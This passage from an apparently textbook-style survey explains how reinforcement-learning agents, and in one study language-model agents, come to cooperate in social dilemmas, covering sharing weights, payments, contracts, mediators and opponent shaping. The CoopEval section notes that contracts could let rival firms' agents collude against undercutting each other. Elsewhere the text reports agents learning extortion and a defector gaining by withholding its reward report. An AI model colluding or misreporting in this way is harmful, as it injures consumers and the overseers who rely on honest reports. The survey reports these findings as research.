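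The last column records a side effect. When scoring brought nothing or a penalty, a rally could only end in a loss, so the agents learned not to serve, even though a shared penalty gave them a reason to cooperate once a rally began. Play then resumed only when a random exploratory action launched the ball, after roughly 400 frames.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-against-five video game Dota 2, used a sharing weight that changed during training. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it "team spirit" and write it as $\tau$. If a hero, the character an agent controls, earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the agent is trained on

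$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

The average includes the agent's own reward, so at $\tau = 0.3$ its own reward has a weight of 0.76 and each teammate's has a weight of 0.06. At $\tau = 0.8$ the weights are 0.36 and 0.16, and at $\tau = 1$ all five are 0.2. Agents shared rewards only within their team, and each agent's reward also fell by the average reward of its opponents.

Berner and colleagues wanted $\tau = 1$ in the end, because only the team can win. They started at 0.3 to make credit assignment easier. The agents also earned points for things like collecting gold and damaging buildings, and a low $\tau$ tied these points more closely to each agent's own actions while the agent learned to move and fight. OpenAI raised the weight from 0.3 to 1.0 over the ten months that ended with a win against the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. In a second run with a simpler schedule,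 the weight began to rise to 0.8 after 13 days. The researchers had planned a final rise to 1.0, but the agents matched the original system's skill before then.

A smaller experiment compared fixed values of team spirit early in training. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress up to a skill of about 125, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat Team OG scores 254. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 then overtook it, and 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later, but the comparison stopped well before that stage.

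Starting with a low weight on others' rewards is riskier in a social dilemma, because the agents may learn to defect before the weight rises. They may still unlearn this, since agents in Commons Harvest stopped overharvesting once the weight was large enough. But if the final weight is too low, they could keep defecting.

### Envy, guilt and preferred shares

A sharing weight makes every increase in another agent's reward equally welcome, whoever is ahead. Economists and psychologists have long described people who care about the comparison itself. In the inequity-aversion model, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player dislikes both falling behind and getting ahead:

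$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The first penalty, with strength $\alpha$, is a simple model of envy, and the second, with strength $\beta$, is a simple model of guilt. For the charging robots, guilt lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to $4 - 4\beta$, so greed disappears once $\beta$ reaches $1/4$. Fear remains, because a robot that cooperates alone still gets 0, and envy lowers this to $-4\alpha$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no envy, cooperating is better if the partner cooperates more than half the time. With $\alpha = 1$ as well, the partner must cooperate more than 5/6 of the time, so judging by the payoff table alone, envy only makes cooperation harder.

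Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied the model to games with many steps. Two agents seldom receive rewards at the same moment in these games, so they compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. In Cleanup, guilt helped groups of five because it immediately lowered an agent's reward for eating while others worked, but it was effective only when enough agents had it. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one agent in five had it, because agents could fine each other and an envious agent fined those who took too much. Envy looks useless in the payoff table because agents there cannot fine each other.

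Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, describes the division of rewards that a person prefers as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training reward:

$$\phi = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - k\,\lvert \phi^{*} - \phi \rvert$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the other agents' average reward, $\phi^*$ is the angle the agent prefers, and $k$ sets how much the preference matters. At 45° the agent prefers equal rewards, and at 90° it prefers everything to go to the others. The angle depends only on proportions, so 1 apple each satisfies a 45° preference as well as 100 each. This may be why populations at 45° reached a total of only 1.1 in Cleanup, while populations at 90° reached 564.

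The altruists at 90° all preferred others to have the apples, so most worked while a few collected nearly everything. Equality in the harvesting game fell to 0.29, compared with 0.90 for selfish agents. Populations with mixed angles averaging 75° did far better in Cleanup, with a total of 1,939 and an equality of 0.87. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference (764 against 666 in the harvesting game and 6 against 1 in Cleanup). The average angle may therefore explain much of the gain. A follow-up by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that mixed angles produce varied policies in several kinds of dilemma, and that an agent trained against this variety copes better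 with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents with positive outcomes, it is

$$u_i = \big[(1-w)\,r_i^{\kappa} + w\,r_j^{\kappa}\big]^{1/\kappa}$$

At $\kappa = 1$ this is the ordinary sharing weight, and lower values of $\kappa$ make unequal outcomes worth less. With $w = 1/2$, rewards of 4 and 0 are worth 2 at $\kappa = 1$ and 1 at $\kappa = 1/2$, while rewards of 2 and 2 are worth 2 at both. The formula uses each agent's future rewards, so an agent that is currently cleaning the river gets credit for the apples it will eat later.

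Pairs of agents played a version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents. Agents trained on their average reward always split into a cleaner and a free-rider. The best setting was $w = 0.7$, which puts more weight on the partner's reward than on the agent's own. Raising $w$ increased the amount of cleaning, but at the most extreme values one agent did most of it. Lowering $\kappa$ divided the work more evenly without changing the total. In Harvest, concern for others prevented overharvesting, but concern for equality did little because agents can earn equal rewards while ruining the commons together.

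### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All of these methods use other agents' rewards to calculate an agent's own. A simulation can supply those rewards, but rival car manufacturers have no reason to share their cars' rewards with each other. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, let each agent estimate others' rewards from its own experience. An agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

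The first test of the method was Escape Room, where three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents with estimated rewards earned twice as much in total as selfish agents, but less than agents that saw the true rewards.

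Comparing only the total number of apples collected in Clean Up would hide large differences in how agents shared the work and the rewards. Agents that valued the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and one of them earned nothing. Agents that combined estimated rewards, inequity aversion and a forecast of future rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

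During training, agents that estimate others' rewards still need the others' observations and actions, which rival firms might guard as closely as their rewards. When agents saw only a small window of the map, the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating because their forecasts were wrong about who was ahead. Agents that valued others' gains, and used the estimates only to adjust the strength of each policy update, kept cooperating.

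The main tests also assumed that all agents value the same events equally. Mohamed and colleagues dropped this assumption in a version of Clean Up where two of the five agents earned 2 per apple instead of 1. The agents with estimated rewards still cooperated, so the method can work without a common scale of value. They also divided rewards more evenly than the agents with true rewards, but neither group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

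### When only one agent is generous

The thresholds for the charging robots assume that both owners adopt the weight. Suppose robot A trains with $w = 0.3$ and robot B trains only on its own deliveries. A learns to keep its charges short and B learns to stay plugged in, so A delivers no parcels an hour and B delivers 4. Further training doesn't change A's behavior, because its mixed reward is 1.2 and would fall to 1 if it stayed plugged in too. A company that owns both robots is still better off, since two selfish robots would deliver only 2 parcels an hour in total. But if A has a different owner, that owner loses the one parcel an hour that a selfish robot would have delivered.

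In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues object to built-in altruism because self-interested owners of agents may have no reason to adopt it. Their later results from Commons Harvest support this objection. An agent earned more with a selfish policy than with a cooperative one, no matter how many of the other six agents cooperated.

The Stag Hunt is different because greed gives players no reason to defect. A hunter trained with $w$ above 1/3 learns to hunt stag whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner then does best by joining in, so both receive 4. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* reports the same effect in experiments on larger games, where making a single agent care about its partners can raise that agent's own long-run payoff. In Chicken, by contrast, a generous driver always gives way and gets 1 while its selfish partner gets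 4. An owner who controls only one agent can therefore safely give it a high sharing weight if fear is the partner's only reason to defect. If the partner can also gain by exploiting a cooperator, the owner needs some way to make the partner share in return.

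## Payments, penalties and contracts between agents

Paying a selfish partner for cooperating, or fining it for defecting, can make it cooperate. In the charging example, robot B lowers its own reward by 1 and raises robot A's by 3 when it keeps its charges short, whatever A does. If A paid B between 1 and 3 for each round of short charges, both would be better off. A payment of $b$ changes the bracket that sets the direction of B's learning from −1 to $b-1$, so B learns to cooperate once $b$ exceeds 1.

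Giving agents a reason to pay is harder. Once B has kept its charges short, A already has its extra 3 and earns more by keeping the money. Researchers have tried three solutions: an outside planner that tries to maximize the group's total reward, agents that learn how their payments change a partner's later behaviour, and contracts that oblige agents to pay what they promised.

### A planner that anticipates the next update

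Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, studied a planner that observes what two learners do and then adds a reward or a penalty to each one's payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach such a planner very little. A payment does not change the payoffs the learners have just earned from the game, only what they do after their next update. The planner therefore works out that update in advance. If learner $i$ has preference $\theta_i$, learning rate $\eta_i$ and expected reward $V_i^{\text{tot}}$, including payments, its next step will be

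$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \frac{\partial V_i^{\text{tot}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Let $V$ be the learners' total reward without the payments. For small steps, the update changes it by about

$$\sum_i \Delta\theta_i \, \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The planner adjusts its payments to maximise this sum minus a charge for the payments themselves. It ends up paying for whatever moves a learner towards behaviour that raises the sum.

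Suppose the planner pays each charging robot a bonus $b$ for cooperating. Without the charge, the rule raises $b$ in proportion to the sum of $2p_i^2(1-p_i)^2$ over the two robots, where $p_i$ is robot $i$'s probability of cooperating. The bonus keeps growing, and once it passes 1 the robots start to cooperate more. But the bonus grows slowly when the robots almost never cooperate, and the robots also learn slowly then, so a planner introduced after they have settled on defection will need a long time to learn what to pay.

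In the experiments, each learner began with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were the same as those for the charging robots. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
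| 4,000 rounds after it stopped | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation fully outlasted the planner only in the Stag Hunt. The hunters started well below the threshold, again one half. The planner's payments raised them above it, and their own rewards then kept them there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed without the planner. The Chicken runs varied widely. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game, so longer runs would probably have ended with less of it.

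Continued intervention can require only small payments. A planner can reward cooperation while it is rare, then punish defection once that is rare, which takes even smaller payments. The planner learned to make this switch from bonuses to fines, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero as the learners stopped defecting, though it still had to be ready to fine them.

These results depend on a well-funded and well-informed planner. When Baumann and colleagues let the planner only move reward between the two learners, mutual cooperation was still 91% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 99% in Chicken, but 69% in the Stag Hunt. The spread in the Stag Hunt suggests that about seven runs succeeded and three failed. Redistribution cannot raise the total reward of two stag hunters or lower that of two hare hunters. When the planner had to estimate expected rewards from play, mutual cooperation fell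 to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, and the average payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. A planner outside a simulation would have to work from such estimates, see everyone's actions, and have the authority to fine them, as a road authority does when it charges tolls.

### Gifts and learned payments

Without a planner, the agents have to reward each other. In the simplest method, gifting, each agent has an extra action that sends reward to another. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In the other, each agent gives from a separate allowance that runs down during the episode.

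A selfish agent can accept gifts without cooperating. If A gives B a reward of 1 every round, B gains 1 whether or not it hogs the charger, so the gift adds no reason to cooperate. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, point out that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. It can still affect which equilibrium learners reach. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, found that gifting enlarged the basin of attraction of the best equilibrium in risky coordination games. Gifting is therefore more promising for a Stag Hunt than for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

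A payment can also depend on what the recipient does, but then the payer has to learn which payments work. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by what follows in the same episode, while a payment may take many updates to change the recipient's behaviour. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore gave each agent a payment function separate from its policy. Their method, LIO, repeats four steps:

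1. The agents play an episode, and each one's payment function sets rewards for the others according to their actions.
2. The recipients update their policies, counting these payments as part of their reward.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment function to raise what it earned from the environment in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

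Like the planner, the payer learns from how its payments change the recipient's next policy, but it tries to raise its own reward rather than the total. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they calculate their updates exactly. In experiments, LIO agents solved the lever game Escape Room and found a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup. Each payer must observe the other agents' actions and know or estimate how those agents learn.

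### When one side loses

A payer that learns in this way also learns to stop paying if its partner keeps working without payment. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) demonstrated this in a two-agent Escape Room where leaving earns 1.1 and pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent ended up with the whole exit reward, while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments stopped and did worse than if it had never accepted one.

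Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, which ended the exploitation. Cooperation also ended, because neither agent learned to offer a payment that the other would keep accepting.

Paying another agent can also leave the payer worse off. In Cleanup, an agent that picked apples paid its partner to clean the river and finished with a reward of −60, while the cleaner finished with +100. Whenever the picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Two independent learners earned 5 each, so payments raised the pair's total from 10 to 40 but left the picker 65 worse off.

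### Payments when the reward scale changes

Even a well-chosen payment can stop working if the rewards around it change. The January 2026 study *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* shows why, using an earlier method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the tokens add $2x$ to each agent's reward when both cooperate, and move $x$ from the defector to the cooperator when only one does. Cooperation is then an agent's best choice only if

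$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

For the charging robots, a token worth 1 is enough. If their owners start scoring 10 points per parcel, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the token must be worth 10. With a token of 1, a robot facing a cooperator gets 32 by cooperating and 39 by defecting. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change how much the token must be worth. Many learning algorithms rescale rewards before each update, but as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* explains, this does not restore the ratio between the payment and the reward. LIO has a related weakness, because its payments are capped.

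The study's own method, DRIVE, bases the payment on the agents' rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this figure from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest value it receives to its own reward, and the neighbour's reward changes by the opposite amount.

Suppose A keeps hogging the charger until B's average has fallen to 0. B answers 0 − 4 = −4, so A's reward drops from 4 to 0 and B's rises from 0 to 4. This swaps $T$ and $S$, making cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. The swap is complete only after repeated defection. If the two have cooperated for a long time, B's average is still close to 3, its answer is about −1, and A ends up with about 3. A first defection therefore gains A almost nothing, and later ones leave it with less. Multiplying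 all rewards by 10 also multiplies the answers by 10, so the effect doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The same is true of a fixed sharing weight, because its threshold depends only on ratios between payoffs.

The experiments covered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a 12-agent harvesting game, with 20 runs of each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the three larger games. The researchers then changed the reward scale during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times the original and a decline to about 2% of it. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under three of the changes. Under the fourth, in which rewards swung irregularly, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, deteriorated in every case except the harvesting game with steadily rising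 rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no payments at all. LIO maintained its performance only in the four-agent coin game.

DRIVE depends on agents, especially defectors, reporting their gains honestly. A robot that hogs the charger and never sends its reward keeps its full reward of 4. The study argues that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange, but its payoff table gives the silent defector $T$ and its partner $S$. This is a serious gap if the robots belong to rival firms. The proofs also assume that every agent's reward changes by the same factor. If only one firm rescored its parcels, the reward differences would mix different units.

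### Reputation as part of the reward

Agents can also penalise each other without transferring anything. In Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, neighbours rate each other, and an agent's average rating $P_i$, between 0 and 1, scales part of its reward:

$$r_i = \big[\beta + (1-\beta)P_i\big]\, r_i^{\text{env}}$$

Here $r_i^{\text{env}}$ is what the agent earned in the game, and $\beta$ is the share that does not depend on its reputation. Each agent learns how to rate others and is not programmed to rate cooperators highly. It learns this, as LIO learns payments, from how its neighbours treat it after they have responded to its ratings. It also receives a small penalty for disagreeing with others' ratings.

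The researchers placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbours, and scaled the payoffs so that $R = 1$ and $P = 0$.

| Share of agents cooperating | Mild dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1) | Harsher dilemma (T = 1.3, S = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations also affect rewards | 100% | 98% |

Knowing a partner's reputation was enough for agents to cooperate in the mild dilemma, but in the harsher one reputation had to affect their rewards. Cooperation usually fell at first, because agents had not yet learned to tell cooperators from defectors, and recovered as their ratings became more accurate. The method works only if every agent's designer builds the ratings into its training. This makes it more like a sharing weight than a payment, and a self-interested owner could set $\beta = 1$ and ignore its agent's reputation.

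### Signed transfers

A contract solves the problem of the payer that keeps its money, because the agents agree to the payment before they act. Suppose both robots sign a contract under which a robot that hogs the charger while the other does not must transfer 1.5 to it. Their game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

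Cooperating is now better against a cooperator (3 against 2.5) and against a defector (1.5 against 1). For a transfer of $x$, these comparisons require $R > T - x$ and $S + x > P$, so

$$x > \max\{T-R,\ P-S\}$$

For the robots, any transfer above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, and at exactly 1 they are indifferent. The transfer has the same effect as a sharing weight of $x/(T-S)$, so the limit of 1 corresponds to the weight of 1/4. Nobody has to impose the transfer, because each robot expects 1 without the contract and 3 with it, which gives both a reason to sign. Both then cooperate, so the transfer never takes place.

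Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, which any other agent can veto. If they all accept, the contract changes their rewards but doesn't restrict their actions. In Cleanup, an agent might offer another a fixed sum for each square of river it cleans. Willis and colleagues also prefer contracts that govern rewards to ones that govern actions, because actions can be harder to specify and enforce.

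Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents see the full state and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. The total may be divided very unequally, and in the proof the proposer always keeps the whole gain. For example, robot A could add a signing fee of 2, payable by B. A would then end up with 5 and B with 1, the same as B gets by refusing.

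In complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with this method earned a total reward close to that of a single controller running all the agents, and sometimes higher. A single controller could in principle copy anything the separate agents do, so where it earned less, it had probably not finished learning.

Once agents sign a contract, the modeled environment enforces it by changing their rewards automatically, so nobody can refuse to pay. Somebody must also be able to tell who broke the terms. This generally requires observing everyone's actions, unless the resulting state shows who was responsible, as a meter on the charger would.

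### Mediators

A mediator acts for agents instead of moving rewards between them. It publishes its plan in advance, and each agent decides whether to let the mediator choose for it. For the charging robots, the plan could be to keep charges short if both robots delegate, and to hog the charger for a robot if only that one delegates. If both delegate, each gets 3. If one delegates while its partner hogs the charger, it gets 1, the same as if it had hogged too. A robot never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself, and it does better if its partner also delegates.

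The mechanisms need different things from their surroundings:

| Mechanism | Who must observe what | Who enforces it | Common unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside planner | The planner, all actions | The planner | Needed |
| Learned peer payments | Each payer, the others' actions | Nobody; a payer can stop | Needed |
| DRIVE | Neighbours, each other's reported rewards | Nobody; agents must report honestly | Needed |
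| Reputation rewards | Neighbours, each other's actions | Each agent's own designer | Not needed |
| Signed transfer | The enforcer, who broke the terms | A court, a platform or the software | Needed |
| Mediator | The mediator, who has delegated | The mediator, by acting for them | Not needed |

### CoopEval: mechanisms for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that involve no payments: repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose past moves are visible. Six language-model agents from 2024 and 2025 played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. Every combination of players ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

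For contracts and mediation, the models had to design the mechanism themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, all voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winning proposal if they accepted it. The scores below run from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation). The last column gives results for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

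| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, partner's past visible | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, longer chain of histories visible | 0.23 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the few cooperative agents when there was no mechanism, and removed the agents that handled the mechanism badly when there was one. Much of the gap between contracts and mediation arose because two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so would have benefited them. The ranking for mixed populations may therefore change with stronger models, and the near-perfect scores after selection suggest that the gap would shrink.

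A group often needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, as would 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, and for most models only 50% to 67% of proposals met this standard. Models also gained unequally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, above the payoff from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in this setting.

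They also prove that all four types of mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium, if agents in the repeated games expect enough further rounds and, when partners change, can see enough of the past. Bad equilibria remain, however, because if everyone expects everyone else to reject the contract and defect, nobody gains by acting differently. The stronger guarantee from Christoffersen and colleagues applies to a different procedure, in which a single proposer can claim the whole gain.

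CoopEval's software observed every action, carried out every transfer and counted everyone's points in the same unit. Rival firms would have to build a system that does all of this, and some should not be allowed to because they could use it to collude. Two sellers, for example, could sign a contract like the robots', but against undercutting each other instead of hogging the charger. Tewolde and colleagues warn of such collusion.

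## Cooperation among agents with selfish rewards

Sharing weights, payments and contracts all change what an agent gains from its own or its partner's choices. Selfish agents can sometimes cooperate without any such change if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose robot B keeps its charges short until robot A first hogs the charger, and from then on stays plugged in for ever. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. If A always keeps its charges short, it receives 3 in every round. If it hogs the charger, it receives 4 once and at most 1 in every later round. With discounting, cooperation is the better choice if

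$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} > T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

For the charging robots, the threshold is 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and hogging 13. A's reward still counts only its own deliveries, and hogging still earns A one more parcel in the current round.

Two selfish robots that both play grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium at any discount factor above 1/3. Memory makes this cooperative equilibrium possible, but two robots that always hog the charger are still in equilibrium, because a robot that cooperates with such a partner only lowers its own reward.

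### Why simple learners often miss it

In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) calculated how often learning agents reach each equilibrium. Their agents remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round, so each has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only after mutual cooperation (a forgetful grim trigger), or defect only after mutual cooperation. The agents play a long batch of rounds, learn the best reply to their partner's current rule, and then revise their own. Always defecting is the best reply to three of the four rules, while grim trigger is the best reply only to itself. Agents that start with random rules and switch straight to the best reply therefore end up cooperating with probability 1/4 and defecting with probability 3/4.

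Exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain because a random defection interrupts it. If the charging robots acted at random in one round out of ten, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.38, according to the formula that Martucci and colleagues derive.

Most learning algorithms move their estimates only part of the way after each batch. This doesn't change the equilibria, but it can greatly change their basins of attraction. Martucci and colleagues prove only that the probability of reaching cooperation then lies between 1/16 and 3/4. To see why it varies so much, suppose one robot always defects and its partner plays grim trigger. Each robot does best by switching to the other's rule, so the outcome depends on which switches first. After a round of mutual cooperation, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and with hardly any exploration, the defector would gain 17 by cooperating (30 against 13), while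 its partner would gain only 1 by defecting. Because the defector has more to gain, its estimates usually come to favour switching first, and the pair ends up cooperating. With a lower $\gamma$, the defector's gain shrinks, and gradual learning can favour defection.

Grim trigger also assumes that a defector is stuck with the partner it has cheated. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, and a pair starts again from the beginning whenever their actions differ. Cooperating from the first round cannot last here, because a defector would collect 4, restart, and collect 4 again. If the robots instead open with one round of mutual defection, a robot that defects in the second round gets 1 and 4 in turn, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by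 settling down to cooperate. Russell and colleagues call this low-reward opening a "hazing period". If $T$ were 5 instead of 4, the hazing period would have to last two rounds.

They studied a large population in which sequences that earn more than average become more common, a process closer to imitation than to individual trial and error. With $T = 5$, very patient agents and sequences of seven actions, there are 17 stable sequences, only one of which gives the highest reward. The largest basins of attraction belonged to sequences with longer hazing periods than the best one, because a sequence that cooperates early does badly while defection is still common. A population that learns to cooperate may therefore settle on a sequence that earns less than the best one.

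### Opponent shaping

An independent learner improves its policy against the partner's current policy. In 2017, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the learner a reason to consider what the partner would learn next. Their method, LOLA, evaluates a policy by the return it would bring after the partner's next update. If each agent has a single preference $\theta$, agent 1 changes its own by

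$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \delta\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies what agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy by agent 1's influence on the direction of that change.

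For charging robots without memory, the second term is zero. B gains 1 by hogging whether or not A cooperates, so A cannot change the direction of B's learning. Once the robots can react to the previous round, A can make cooperation better for B by cooperating after B does, and the second term rewards A for moving toward this strategy.

To calculate the term, agent 1 needs its partner's parameters, payoffs and step size, and it assumes the partner is an ordinary gradient learner that does no shaping of its own. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 over 50 runs, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In most cases the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

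A single LOLA agent facing an ordinary learner received −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, and the partner would have done even better by adopting LOLA too. An owner who controls one agent therefore has a selfish reason to use LOLA. The method worked less well when agents had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. About 80% of the coins agents took were their own colour when they knew their partner's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer them. Agents that ignored colour would be at about 50%.

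LOLA's assumption about its partner is also false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which an agent acts on the expectation that its partner will respond. Larger groups are also difficult for LOLA. In a donation game with ten agents, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents which learned to judge each other from experience and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA agents.

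### Varied partners instead of a model of the partner

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to shape each other without being told how the other one learns, if they train with enough different partners. Each agent is a small recurrent network that can use the whole history of a 100-round game to choose its next action. It plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner that reacts only to the previous round, with cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

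The agents trained only on their own rewards, using either a standard policy-gradient method or a new method that plans with a learned model of the game. Both kinds learned to cooperate with other learning agents. Both ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random partners, or kept them but identified each one at the start of the game.

The second result is the more surprising one, because better information made things worse. Weis and colleagues explain it by training the agents in stages:

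1. An agent that meets only random fixed partners learns to work out each partner's policy during the game and to adjust its own play accordingly. It does this without any change to its network's weights.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it steered the frozen agent towards cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself.
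3. They then trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within a game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

An agent that knows its partner from the start never has to learn to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to influence. LOLA has to assume a learning rule for the partner, but here the agent experiences the partner's adaptation directly and can learn to influence it the same way it would learn anything else.

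The third stage was reliable only for the planning method. Agents trained with the standard method at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The full mixture of partners produced cooperation with both methods. Weis and colleagues suggest that it could do the same for much larger models, which also adapt to what they read and train on varied material. This hypothesis still needs testing, because their evidence comes from two small networks in one two-action game.

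### Choosing a partner

With more than two agents, a defector may also lose its partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave selfish Q-learners the same payoffs as the charging robots. At the start of each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and chose one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse, and the choice itself earned no reward.

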